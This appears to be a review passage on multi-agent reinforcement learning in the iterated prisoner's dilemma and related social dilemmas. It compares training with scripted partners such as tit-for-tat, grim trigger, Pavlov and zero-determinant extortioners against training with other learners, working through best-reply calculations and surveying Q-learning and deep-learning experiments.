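# Scripted and Learning Partners in Multi-Agent Training: Effects on Cooperation in Social Dilemmas

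## Social dilemmas and the partners an agent trains with

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does. For example, two fleets fishing the same stock each earn more by landing more fish, but the stock collapses if neither holds back. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, build simplified versions of these games to study what the agents learn to do. The reward for cooperating depends on how the other player responds, so what an agent learns depends heavily on who it trains with.

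An early study, *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996), paired simple learning programs with either another learner or tit-for-tat, a fixed rule that cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. The payoffs and the learning method were the same in both cases. Every learner came to play optimally against tit-for-tat, which in the main experiments meant cooperating. Barto (1996) reported in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Neural Networks* that "clear cooperation seldom emerged" between two learners.

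### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the partner does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two selfish players end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3.

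Game theorists write the four payoffs as T (temptation, 5), R (reward, 3), P (punishment, 1) and S (sucker, 0). According to Barto, a game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S > 2P. The second condition makes steady cooperation, which earns each player 3 points a round, better than taking turns exploiting each other, which averages 2.5. It also makes the total from a lopsided round, with 5 points for one player and none for the other, larger than the total from mutual defection, which matters for measurement later on.

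Other games count as social dilemmas under the looser definition in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017). Mutual cooperation must earn more than mutual defection, being exploited, or an even mix of exploiting and being exploited. The game must also contain at least one of two temptations to defect: greed (T > R), where exploiting a cooperator earns more than cooperating with one, or fear (P > S), where defecting against a defector earns more than cooperating with one. The prisoner's dilemma contains both.

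A selfish player has no reason to cooperate if the game is played only once. Repetition changes this because a player can respond to what the partner did before. Researchers add up payoffs over many rounds using a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later payoffs count. One can also read γ as the chance that another round follows. The return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r₀ is the first round's payoff, so a steady payoff of r per round is worth r/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.95, the value Sandholm and Crites mostly used, endless mutual cooperation is worth 60 and endless mutual defection 20. A player who defects once against a cooperator immediately gains 2 points. Whether the player loses more than that later depends on γ and on the partner's rule.

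### Dilemmas played out in time

Few real dilemmas offer cooperation as a single action. Leibo and colleagues argue that cooperativeness is a property of a policy, the learned or written rule by which an agent chooses its actions, and that it comes in degrees. In their game Gathering, two players collect apples on a grid and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other player. A policy that fires often counts as defecting, though no single step does. To test whether such a game is a social dilemma, they measure how often each policy fires. Policies below one threshold form a peaceful group, those above a higher threshold form an aggressive group, and those in between are left out. They then play policies from these groups against each other and use the long-run returns as R, P, S and T. If these satisfy the social dilemma inequalities, the game is a *sequential* social dilemma.

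The other standard case is a shared resource that players can over-harvest. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, simulated an orchard in which apples regrow faster when more apples hang nearby, and a patch picked bare stays bare for the rest of the episode. An agent alone in the orchard learned to harvest sustainably, but a group of learners did not, at least for a long stretch. At first the group wandered at random and collected nearly as much as it ever would. Then each agent got better at finding apples, and from about episode 900 the stock collapsed in every episode. At the lowest point, the agents collected less than half as much as they had when acting at random.

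This is a clear instance of over-competition, which means defecting or taking so much that the learner's own long-run return, or the group's, falls below what was attainable. The attainable return depends on the partner. Against a partner that always defects, a player can earn at most 1 point a round in the prisoner's dilemma, so a learner that defects there loses nothing. Two learners stuck in mutual defection, however, each earn 2 points a round less than they could have.

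### How an agent learns, and from whom

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, acts, receives a reward and adjusts its policy to raise its expected return. Q-learning, the method in the 1996 experiment, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step, the agent moves that estimate a fraction α of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another. A learner that remembers only the last round of the prisoner's dilemma has four states (both players cooperated, both defected, only the learner defected, or only its partner defected) and two actions, so it keeps eight estimates.

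Du, Leibo and colleagues note in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) that Q-learning provably converges on the optimal values if there are finitely many states and actions and the learning rate α is suitable. The proof assumes that the environment follows fixed rules. A scripted partner satisfies this assumption if the learner's state includes whatever the partner reacts to, but a partner that is also learning violates it, because its behaviour changes and the learner's estimates become outdated. Du and colleagues use "naive learner" for an algorithm that treats the other agents as part of a static environment.

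A scripted training partner follows a rule that someone wrote by hand or drew at random, and the rule never changes during training. A frozen partner learned its policy earlier, and its weights are fixed while other agents train with it. For example, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, trained an agent to switch between a cooperative and an adversarial policy, froze it, and used it to teach learners that would otherwise have ended up defecting. A frozen partner can therefore behave in far more complicated ways than a scripted one, even though its policy is just as fixed.

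A learning partner updates its own policy during the same run. In self-play, the learning partners are copies of the agent. A mixed pool contains both scripts and learners. In Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues' *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), for example, each learner plays half its episodes against another learner and half against a randomly drawn script.

The scripts are mostly familiar strategies from game theory. All those in the table are memory-one strategies, which depend only on what both players did in the previous round, so five probabilities of cooperating describe each of them completely. In each pair of letters, C stands for cooperate and D for defect, and the script's own last move comes first.

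| Script | Rule | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates whatever happens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | Defects whatever happens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates first, then copies the partner's last move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | Cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects forever | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
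| Pavlov | Cooperates first, then switches its move after a bad payoff | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Random memory-one | Keeps to five probabilities drawn at random | any | any | any | any | any |

*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma for Species* (Hingston, 2009) lists tit-for-tat, grim trigger and Pavlov among the well-known strategies. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger are reciprocators, meaning that they cooperate on condition that the partner does. After a partner defects, tit-for-tat resumes cooperating once the partner makes one cooperative move, while grim trigger never cooperates again.

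Weis and colleagues generate random memory-one scripts by drawing each of the five probabilities uniformly. For a given last move of its own, a script is therefore as likely to reward a partner's defection as to punish it, so a pool of these scripts is varied but does not reciprocate on average. Random memory-one scripts also differ from the players in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025), which ignore the history and defect each round with a fixed probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.

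### Measuring cooperation

Du and colleagues found little consensus on how to measure cooperativeness, with many metrics made for a single task. Four measures recur often enough to allow comparison across studies. The cooperation rate is the share of rounds in which an agent cooperates. An agent's own return is what it earns, and the group return is the sum over all players. Loss to an exploiter is what an agent gives up when it meets a defector. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, define it as the agent's score against a defector minus the score a defector would have had in its place. In the prisoner's dilemma, always cooperating loses 1 point in every round on this measure, while tit-for-tat loses 1 point in the first round and nothing afterwards.

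The cooperation rate is the easiest of these measures to report, but also the easiest to misread. An agent that always cooperates and an agent that plays tit-for-tat both cooperate 100% of the time with a tit-for-tat partner, and they behave differently only if their partner defects.

Lerer and Peysakhovich measured how large that difference can be in Coins, a grid game in which a player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin is the other player's colour. They compared agents trained to maximise the joint score with a reciprocator called approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which cooperates until its partner's gains from cheating pass a threshold and then defects for a while. Paired with their own kind, the pure cooperators averaged 68 points and the reciprocators 63. Against a defector, the pure cooperators scored 58 points less than a defector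 would have, and the reciprocators 16 points less. A partner playing a pure cooperator earned 41 points more by cheating than by cooperating, while a partner playing the reciprocator earned 33 points more by cooperating. An evaluation that paired these agents only with their own kind would therefore have ranked the pure cooperators slightly higher, even though they were easier to exploit.

Group return can also mislead, because it can rise when one player is being exploited. When a learner facing a constant defector switches from defecting to cooperating, the total rises from 2 points a round to 5, all of it going to the defector. One therefore has to read group return alongside each player's own return. It is still the natural measure of over-competition. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a test suite for language-model agents, expresses it as a gap, which is the best attainable welfare minus the actual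 welfare, divided by the best attainable welfare minus a reference level. If the reference is mutual defection, two players who alternate between exploiting and being exploited have a gap of (6 − 5)/(6 − 2), or a quarter.

Other measures look at what an agent does after particular events. *M3-BENCH* includes a retaliation rate (how often the agent defects just after its partner has) and a forgiveness rate (how often it cooperates once a partner that had defected cooperates again). *SODE* (2026), also on language-model agents, measures how far an agent cuts its cooperation after a betrayal. These measures come much closer to capturing reciprocity than a plain average does, but they depend on the partner doing something the agent can respond to. Retaliation can't be observed, for example, if the partner never defects. This is a good reason to test with scripted partners. *Identifying Cooperative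 Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* does this, measuring exploitability only against always-defect and unprovoked defection only against always-cooperate.

In games that unfold over time, a measure of cooperation that counts hostile acts can fall while the group's outcome improves. Leibo and colleagues treat frequent use of the beam in Gathering as defection. In the orchard game of Perolat and colleagues, however, the harvest recovered from its collapse as agents used a beam more often. Players hit by the beam sat out for 25 steps, so fewer were picking at any moment and the apples grew back.

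### What changes when a script replaces a learner

Replacing a learning partner with a scripted one often changes four things at once: whether the partner stays the same during training, whether it reciprocates, how varied the partners are, and whether the learner can identify its partner.

The two partners Sandholm and Crites compared differed in two ways at once. Tit-for-tat follows a fixed strategy and answers cooperation with cooperation, whereas a second learner starting from random estimates does neither reliably. Their result could mean that learning is easier against a fixed partner or that a reciprocator makes cooperation worth learning, and comparing only these two partners does not show which.

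Two later experiments help separate the effects of a partner's stability from those of its reciprocity. Lerer and Peysakhovich paired untrained selfish learners with fixed teachers in the game Coins. Learners paired with a pure cooperator learned to exploit it, those paired with a defector learned to grab coins as well, and only those paired with a reciprocator learned to cooperate. All three teachers were fixed, so stability alone does not teach cooperation. Morri and colleagues varied stability instead. Their switching agent induced cooperation both when it was frozen and when it and its partner were still learning. Reciprocity therefore seems more important than stability, although the designers built it into that agent, while two ordinary learners would have to discover it by chance.

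Variety matters because a learner that trains with only one script can settle on a single response to it. No single response suits a whole pool of random scripts, so the learner has to work out from its partner's moves what kind of partner it has met. When Weis and colleagues removed the scripts and trained learners only with each other, play fell into mutual defection. But that comparison removed stable partners, varied partners, and an initial round of training on games between random scripts all at once, so it does not show which removal caused the defection.

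Learners in the mixed pool normally get no information about their partner's identity. In a cleaner test of whether this remaining difference matters, Weis and colleagues started each episode by giving each learner either the script's five probabilities or a flag marking another learner. The learners again ended in mutual defection. This question doesn't arise in most two-player experiments, because a learner that only ever meets tit-for-tat in effect knows who it is playing without a label.

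## Theory: what each kind of partner makes it pay to learn

A partner that never changes is part of the environment for the agent that trains with it. The learner is then the only decision-maker in the game, so it has a definite best reply, which is the policy that earns the most against that particular partner. *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2006) points out that Q-learning converges on this policy under the conditions given earlier, provided that the learner keeps trying every action in every state. One can therefore work out in advance what a learner that meets these conditions will end up doing with any scripted partner.

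### Best replies to a single script

Scripts that don't respond to the learner are the easiest to analyse. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability x in every round, whatever has happened before. Defecting earns the learner 2 points more than cooperating if the partner cooperates, and 1 point more if it defects, so the average gain is 2x + (1 − x) = 1 + x points a round. Nothing the learner does changes x, so no later loss offsets this gain. The best reply is therefore to defect against always-cooperate (x = 1), always-defect (x = 0) and everything in between. The gain from defecting is larger when the script cooperates more often.

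Tit-for-tat is different because it plays whatever the learner played last. The learner's own last move is thus the only thing it needs to track, which leaves three plans worth comparing: always cooperate, always defect, or alternate between defecting and cooperating. Their returns are

- always cooperate: 3/(1 − γ)
- always defect: 5 + γ/(1 − γ)
- alternate, defecting first: 5/(1 − γ²)

Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation beats steady defection when γ exceeds 1/2, but it beats alternation only when γ exceeds 2/3. Each defection in the alternating pattern gains 2 points immediately and loses 3 one round later, when the learner cooperates with a defecting partner and gets 0 instead of 3, so cooperation is better only if 3γ exceeds 2. Alternation is best when γ is between 1/4 and 2/3, and steady defection is best below 1/4. At the 0.95 that Sandholm and Crites mostly used, cooperation earns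 60, alternation 51.3 and steady defection 24, so cooperation was the best of the three for their learners.

The table gives the returns at γ = 0.9 for the scripts introduced earlier, along with one that flips a coin.

| Script | Always cooperating earns | Always defecting earns | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 50 | Defect |
| Coin flip | 15 | 30 | Defect |
| Always defect | 0 | 10 | Defect |
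| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 14 | Cooperate |
| Grim trigger | 30 | 14 | Cooperate |
| Pavlov | 30 | 31.1 | Defect |

Grim trigger makes cooperation the best reply from γ = 1/2, because a learner that has defected once can't restore cooperation and so gains nothing by alternating between defection and cooperation. In theory, this makes grim trigger better than tit-for-tat for teaching cooperation, but a single exploratory defection ends cooperation for the rest of the game. Unless games restart often, the learner rarely returns to the state in which cooperating is the best reply, so the condition that it keeps trying every action in every state fails. Against tit-for-tat, the learner can restore cooperation with one cooperative move.

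The result for Pavlov may be surprising, since two Pavlov players cooperate with each other indefinitely. When its partner defects, Pavlov defects in the next round. If the partner defects again in that round, Pavlov goes back to cooperating. Compared with mutual cooperation, the defector gains 2 points in one round and loses 2 in the next. Since later points count for less, the gain always slightly outweighs the loss. A slightly higher reward for mutual cooperation would reverse this, which also matters for learning partners.

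### Partners of unknown type

A learner facing a single script gains nothing from a longer memory than the script's. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that for any strategy with a longer memory than its opponent's, some strategy with the opponent's memory length produces the same scores against that opponent in an indefinitely repeated game. A longer memory can help when the learner doesn't know which script it has met.

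Suppose some partners always cooperate, the rest play tit-for-tat, and γ is 0.9. A learner that always cooperates gets a return of 30 with either kind and can't tell them apart. To find out which it is facing, it has to defect once. Both players move at the same time, so the learner must choose its second move before it sees any reaction. If it cooperates on that move, then against tit-for-tat it gets 5, then 0, then 3 a round, for a return of 5 + 0 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.3. Against an unconditional cooperator it gets 5, then 3, and then 5 a round, because it sees no punishment and goes back to defecting. That return is 5 + 2.7 + 0.81 × 50 = 48.2. Testing therefore lowers the learner's return by 0.7 with tit-for-tat and raises it by 18.2 with an unconditional cooperator. It raises the expected return if unconditional cooperators make up more than 0.7/18.9, or about 3.7%, of the partners.

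The threshold is far higher if the reciprocators play grim trigger. After defecting once, the learner can do no better than to keep defecting, which earns 14 points in total. Compared with always cooperating, this loses 16 points against grim trigger and gains 20 against an unconditional cooperator, so defecting raises the learner's expected return only if unconditional cooperators make up more than 16/36 of the partners, about 44%. The gap between the two thresholds widens with more patient learners. At γ = 0.95, the threshold is 2.2% with tit-for-tat and 47% with grim trigger. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger behave identically until someone defects, and a learner paired only with either one learns to cooperate. When some partners are unconditional cooperators, however, a learner loses little by defecting to find them if the other partners play tit-for-tat.

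The low-loss test also requires a memory longer than one round. A learner that has just identified an unconditional cooperator and one that has been cooperating with tit-for-tat all along have both just had a round of mutual cooperation. If they remember only that round, they must act the same way. A learner with such a short memory can still use a cruder test: defect until the partner defects, then cooperate from then on. This earns 50 against an unconditional cooperator and 27.8 against tit-for-tat, so it earns more than always cooperating once unconditional cooperators make up more than about 10% of the pool. A longer memory can therefore make a learner less cooperative in the same pool.

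Adding constant defectors to a pool of tit-for-tat partners does less harm than adding unconditional cooperators. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and a constant defector does not, so the learner can tell them apart after one round without testing them. If the learner cooperates first and then plays the best response to its partner, it earns 30 with tit-for-tat and 9 with a defector. If it defects first, it earns 29.3 and 10. Cooperating first is better as long as defectors make up less than about 41% of the pool. With either opening, the learner ends up cooperating with tit-for-tat and defecting against defectors. An ideal learner therefore has reason to treat partners differently when the pool contains defectors, and to test whether its partner can be exploited when the pool contains unconditional cooperators.

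### Cooperation on bad terms

A script can also make full cooperation the best reply while keeping most of the benefit for itself. Press and Dyson call this extortion. Their scripts need only a one-round memory, and they force a fixed relation between the two players' average scores:

extorter's score − 1 = χ × (partner's score − 1)

Here 1 is the payoff for mutual defection, and χ (chi) is the extortion factor. At χ = 3, the extorter gains three points above that payoff for every point its partner gains above it.

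It may seem odd that one player can impose such a relation on another who is free to do anything. The reason is a simple piece of bookkeeping. Let v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄ be the shares of rounds that end in CC, CD, DC and DD, with the script's move first, and let p₁ to p₄ be the script's probabilities of cooperating after each. Over a long game, the share of rounds in which the script cooperates is the same whether one counts from the first round or the second. Therefore

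(p₁ − 1)v₁ + (p₂ − 1)v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄ = 0

whatever the partner does. The designer of the script chooses the four numbers that multiply the shares. If each is proportional to (script's payoff − 1) − χ(partner's payoff − 1) for that outcome, the equation becomes the extortion relation. Press and Dyson derived the result using determinants, which is why the wider family has the name zero-determinant strategies. In the undiscounted game, tit-for-tat belongs to it, with χ = 1.

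Their example extorter, with χ = 3, cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being exploited, 7/26 after exploiting its partner, and never after mutual defection. With a partner that always cooperates, it defects in 4 rounds out of 11 and averages about 3.73 points a round, while the partner averages 1.91. A partner that always defects ends up with 1 point a round, so it does better by cooperating, though it still gets much less than the 3 points of mutual cooperation. As χ grows, the cooperator's score falls towards 1 and its incentive to cooperate disappears.

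A learner that improves in small steps could get stuck at a worse strategy and never find this best reply. Press and Dyson simulated such learners against an extorter with χ = 5, and all of them reached full cooperation, earning 1.59 to the extorter's 3.94. *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2021) proves a version of this result for games with discounting. A learner that keeps changing its strategy in ways that raise its own payoff, until no further improvement is possible, ends up cooperating in every round, wherever it started. The proof covers extortionate scripts and their generous counterparts, which accept the smaller share. Its conditions hold at payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 if γ is above 1/2.

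People respond in much the same way. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, volunteers played against computer scripts and, after learning, cooperated about as much with extortionate scripts as with generous ones. More than half of the extortionate scripts averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given them.

Extortion shows up in the learner's own return, but not reliably in the cooperation rate or the group return. A learner trained by an extorter can cooperate as fully as one trained by tit-for-tat, and the two players together earn 5.64 points a round, compared with 6 under tit-for-tat. But the learner's own return is more than a third lower with the extorter.

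Press and Dyson point out that a player's only alternative to giving in to an extorter is to refuse, which lowers both players' payoffs, in the hope that the extorter will ask for less. Refusing is futile against a fixed script, because the script will never change. It could work with a partner that is learning, but only if the player takes that learning into account.

### Why two learners slide into defection

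When both players learn, each one's best reply keeps changing. If neither remembers earlier rounds, neither can reciprocate, so at any moment each is in effect playing against a script that doesn't respond to its moves. Defecting then gains 1 + x points a round, as before, and both players drift towards defection.

Memory makes reciprocity possible but doesn't guarantee it. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) analyses a simplified dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses c and the partner gains b. Each strategy consists of two probabilities of cooperating, one for after the partner cooperated and one for after the partner defected. The first minus the second, r, measures how strongly the player reciprocates. If a learner cooperates in one more round, a partner with reciprocity r cooperates in r more rounds on average. The learner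 loses c and gains rb, so it benefits from cooperating more only if the partner's r is greater than c/b.

Randomly initialized learners rarely meet this condition. The average r of randomly drawn strategies is zero, and only one strategy in eight exceeds the threshold when c/b is 1/2. Most partners therefore give a learner no reason to cooperate early in training. The learner and its partner both cooperate less, which soon leaves even less cooperation to respond to. The same reasoning applies at payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where a player who cooperates gives up 1 or 2 points and adds 3 or 4 to the partner's score.

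The other cause is that each learner ignores its effect on what its partner learns. The first player's return, V₁(θ₁, θ₂), depends on both players' policies, θ₁ and θ₂. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁ as if θ₂ were fixed, although θ₂ also changes, partly in response to θ₁. *Learning from induced changes in opponent (re)actions in multi-agent games* ('t Hoen, Bohte and La Poutré, 2005) explains that such a learner may try to exploit a cooperating partner without considering that this will teach the partner to defect.

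They also tested a remedy, an algorithm that estimates how the partner's policy shifts after each of the learner's own actions and corrects the learning step accordingly. Two copies of it learned to cooperate with each other and to answer defection with defection, much like tit-for-tat. But taking the partner's learning into account doesn't always lead to a fair result. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), agents that did so learned to extort ordinary learners, although mutual extortion can also lead to cooperation.

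### When Q-learners cooperate anyway

These arguments describe a tendency, and there are exceptions. Waltman and Kaymak found one where it seems least likely, between two Q-learners with no memory. They assume that exploration becomes vanishingly rare and that the learning rate is 1, so a learner's estimate for each action is the last payoff it got from that action.

The result depends on how the learners explore. Under *Boltzmann exploration*, a learner tries the action with the lower estimated payoff with a probability that falls exponentially as the gap between its two estimates grows. Two cooperating learners estimate 3 points for cooperating and, typically, 1 for defecting, a gap of R − P = 2, and either one can end the cooperation by defecting. Two defecting learners estimate 1 point for defecting and 0 for cooperating, a gap of P − S = 1, but they escape only if both try cooperating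 in the same round. Mutual cooperation therefore lasts longer than mutual defection if R − P > 2(P − S). If the inequality is reversed, the learners end up defecting.

At the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two sides are equal, and the theory predicts mutual cooperation a third of the time. Waltman and Kaymak's experiments, in which exploration faded gradually, included payoffs of 10, 6, 2 and 0, double the standard ones. Both learners were cooperating at the end of 10 runs out of 50 with a learning rate of 1, 9 runs with a rate of 0.5, and none with 0.2 or 0.05. With payoffs of 10, 9, 1 and 0, where cooperation is worth much more, at least 48 runs out of 50 ended in cooperation at every learning rate. Cooperation may also be temporary, as *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) reports for memoryless learners at the standard payoffs.

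Under *ε-greedy exploration*, a learner picks a random action with a small fixed probability ε, however bad that action looks. A random action by one player is then far more likely than random actions by both in the same round, so cooperation breaks down much more easily than it forms. Waltman and Kaymak proved that, given the same assumptions, these learners end up defecting whatever the prisoner's dilemma payoffs. This result depends on the assumption about the learning rate. With payoffs of 10, 9, 1 and 0, no run ended in cooperation at a learning rate of 1, but 48 of 50 did at 0.05.

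In both cases, the learners cooperate because of how they explore and update their estimates, not because cooperation is a best reply. A player without a memory can't punish defection, so each would earn more by defecting against the other's current policy.

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, obtained a stronger kind of cooperation, one that each player has a reason to maintain. Their learners remember the previous round and use ε-greedy exploration. The two players are copies that share one table of value estimates, so their policies always change together. They start by defecting in every state, with optimistic estimates of the value of cooperating.

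In the proof, the learners go through three stages. While both defect, their estimated value of defecting after mutual defection falls towards its true value, 1/(1 − γ) at the standard payoffs. Once it drops below the estimate for cooperating, which they have not yet tested, both players switch to cooperating in the same round. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so for a while they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Defecting after mutual cooperation also earns less than they estimated, because the copy always defects in the same round. When that estimate has fallen far enough, the players cooperate after mutual cooperation as well. They are then playing the Pavlov strategy, and they continue to play it.

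Cooperation here depends largely on the shared table. A lone learner that tried cooperating after mutual defection would meet a defector and get nothing, but two copies sharing a table try it together and get 3 points each. Bertrand and colleagues say the proof depends on this assumption, though they cite simulations in which separate learners also cooperated most of the time. Exploration and learning rates must also be small. In their experiments, cooperation disappeared when the exploration rate ε reached 0.2.

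They also found the same path to Pavlov in a neural network trained by self-play. The network first played 500 training iterations against a partner that moved at random, which taught it to defect. It then played against itself and ended up cooperating.

For this to work, Pavlov must be a best reply to itself. A player who defects against Pavlov gains T − R immediately and loses R − P one round later, so γ must be greater than (T − R)/(R − P). At the standard payoffs this ratio is 1, so no discount factor below 1 is large enough. Bertrand and colleagues' proof therefore doesn't apply to the most common version of the game. This is also why defecting against a scripted Pavlov earned slightly more than cooperating.

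Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, drop the shared table and let two separate learners explore at a constant rate forever. Such learners never settle for good, so the question becomes how much of the time they cooperate. Meylahn and Schäfer compare how easily chance can dislodge a pair of Pavlov players and a pair of constant defectors. For each pair, they find the state in which the preferred action leads the other by the smallest margin, since that is where a run of bad luck is most likely to reverse the choice. They predict that cooperation will dominate if Pavlov's smallest margin is the larger of the two. This happens when γ exceeds

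2(T + P − R − S) / ((1 − ε)[2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T)])

This is a rule of thumb rather than a proof, but it worked well in simulations. The simulations covered 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with ten runs of 200 million rounds for each combination. The rule's macro F1 score, a standard measure of classification accuracy, was between 0.85 and 0.95, while always predicting the same outcome would score at most 0.5.

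The table compares the three conditions under the standard payoffs and under the same payoffs with the reward for mutual cooperation raised from 3 to 4.

| Analysis | Main assumptions | Condition for cooperation | Payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | Payoffs 5, 4, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waltman and Kaymak | No memory, learning rate of 1, vanishing Boltzmann exploration | R − P > 2(P − S) | Exact tie | Met |
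| Bertrand and colleagues | One shared table, one-round memory, optimistic start in mutual defection, little exploration | γ > (T − R)/(R − P) | Impossible | Met if γ > 0.33 |
| Meylahn and Schäfer | Separate learners, one-round memory, constant exploration | γ above the formula's value | Impossible | Met if γ > 0.85 at ε = 0.1 |

None of the three predicts that cooperation will dominate at the standard payoffs, which fits Sandholm and Crites's experiments, where learners without memory always ended up defecting against each other. If the reward for mutual cooperation is one point higher, all three conditions can be met. The finding that independent learners defect therefore depends partly on the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and an experiment that uses only these payoffs may exaggerate how much better a scripted reciprocator is than a learning partner.

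### Learners of different speeds

Wolfe and Plotkin found another exception, in large populations. They simulated 2,500 agents, each playing all the others and adjusting its strategy in whichever direction raised its average payoff fastest. When all agents had the same learning rate, the population ended up always defecting. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39 with the same average, it settled on generous tit-for-tat, which always returns cooperation and, at these payoffs, forgives a defection about half the time.

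The two populations ended up different because of the slow learners. Both populations at first lost nearly all their willingness to forgive, for the reasons given above. But in the mixed-speed population, some slow learners that started as strong reciprocators remained so throughout this phase. There were enough of them to make cooperation worthwhile for other agents, and the incentive grew as more agents began to reciprocate. A slow learner is almost a fixed partner from a fast learner's perspective, so these agents partly filled the role of a scripted reciprocator.

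Cooperation was also robust when learning rates varied. Wolfe and Plotkin disturbed populations that had reached generous tit-for-tat, running 500 simulations with varied learning rates and 500 with uniform rates. The populations with varied rates always returned to full reciprocity, while those with uniform rates never did. Adding a little random noise to the updates also led a uniform population to cooperate.

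The agents in this model have an advantage over most reinforcement learners because they can compute exactly which change would raise their payoff fastest, instead of estimating it from play. The result also depends on population size. For given settings, populations of 1,000 nearly always reached the same outcome, while groups of ten varied from run to run. Two noisy learners on their own still ended up in mutual defection.

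## Two-player experiments with small learning agents

In theory, a patient learner should cooperate with tit-for-tat, while two independent learners should usually end up defecting at payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Experiments with small agents mostly confirm this, though the results depend heavily on the learner's settings. The experiments also show that a learner can cooperate fully with tit-for-tat without learning to reciprocate.

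### Tit-for-tat or another learner

In 1996, Sandholm and Crites compared learners that differed in how many past rounds they could see, how long they kept exploring, and whether they used a lookup table or a recurrent neural network, which can in principle carry information from arbitrarily far back. Learners could play optimally against tit-for-tat regardless of these differences. All of them had difficulty when two learners played each other, but those with longer histories, lookup tables and longer exploration did best. The networks' poor results are mainly of historical interest because networks at the time were very small.

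*Learning through probing* (Anastassacos and Musolesi, 2018) made a similar comparison with larger networks that saw the last four rounds. Trained by Q-learning with γ = 0.99, these networks scored 300 points in 100-round matches with tit-for-tat, the score for cooperating in every round. When two of them trained together, they learned to defect every time. Hyper-Q agents, which also predict the partner's next move, did at least as well against every script but were the quickest to defect against each other. An agent that predicts its partner's moves well has more reason to defect as the partner becomes more likely to defect.

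Some scripts are hard to learn from. One called Prober opens with a fixed series of moves and, depending on how its partner replies, either plays tit-for-tat or defects for the rest of the match. Ordinary Q-learners averaged only 167 points against it, compared with 305 for Hyper-Q agents. A learner can see only the last four rounds, so the opening soon drops out of view and Prober's behaviour can seem to change for no reason.

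A high score against a script doesn't always mean that the learner cooperated. The Sneaky script defects after three cooperative moves in a row, and also whenever its partner has defected more often than it has cooperated. A learner that alternates between cooperating and defecting, starting with cooperation, avoids both triggers and averages 4 points a round. Q-learners averaged 392 points a match against Sneaky and Hyper-Q agents averaged 400, so both had probably learned this strategy or something close to it.

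Barnett and Burden (2022), in *Oases of Cooperation*, tested how far such results depend on the training settings. They used deep Q-networks, which replace the table of estimates with a neural network, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the probability of each action directly. They trained both with many combinations of learning rate and discount factor in games of 100 rounds. With some combinations, the learner always defected, even against tit-for-tat. Barnett and Burden suggest that tit-for-tat retaliates often against learners that are slow to work out how it responds, so they learn to defect too. The 1996 finding that every learner plays optimally against tit-for-tat therefore doesn't extend to all neural networks.

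When both players were learning, deep Q-networks defected at nearly all settings, and PPO agents defected most of the time, possibly because the agents saw the whole history and could tell when the last round was coming, after which nobody can retaliate. Ending the games at random didn't help, but showing the agents less of the history did at a few isolated settings. For example, two PPO agents that saw only the last round cooperated at a learning rate of 0.000001 and a discount factor of 0.9. At ten times that learning rate, one agent learned tit-for-tat, the other learned to defect, and they mostly defected when they played each other.

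This sensitivity has some theoretical support. In *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dolgopolov proves that for a wide class of Q-learning methods, the learning rate and the payoffs determine whether two learners come to cooperate or defect. An experiment that tests two learners with only one learning rate and one set of payoffs is therefore weak evidence about learners in general.

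### What a learner takes from tit-for-tat

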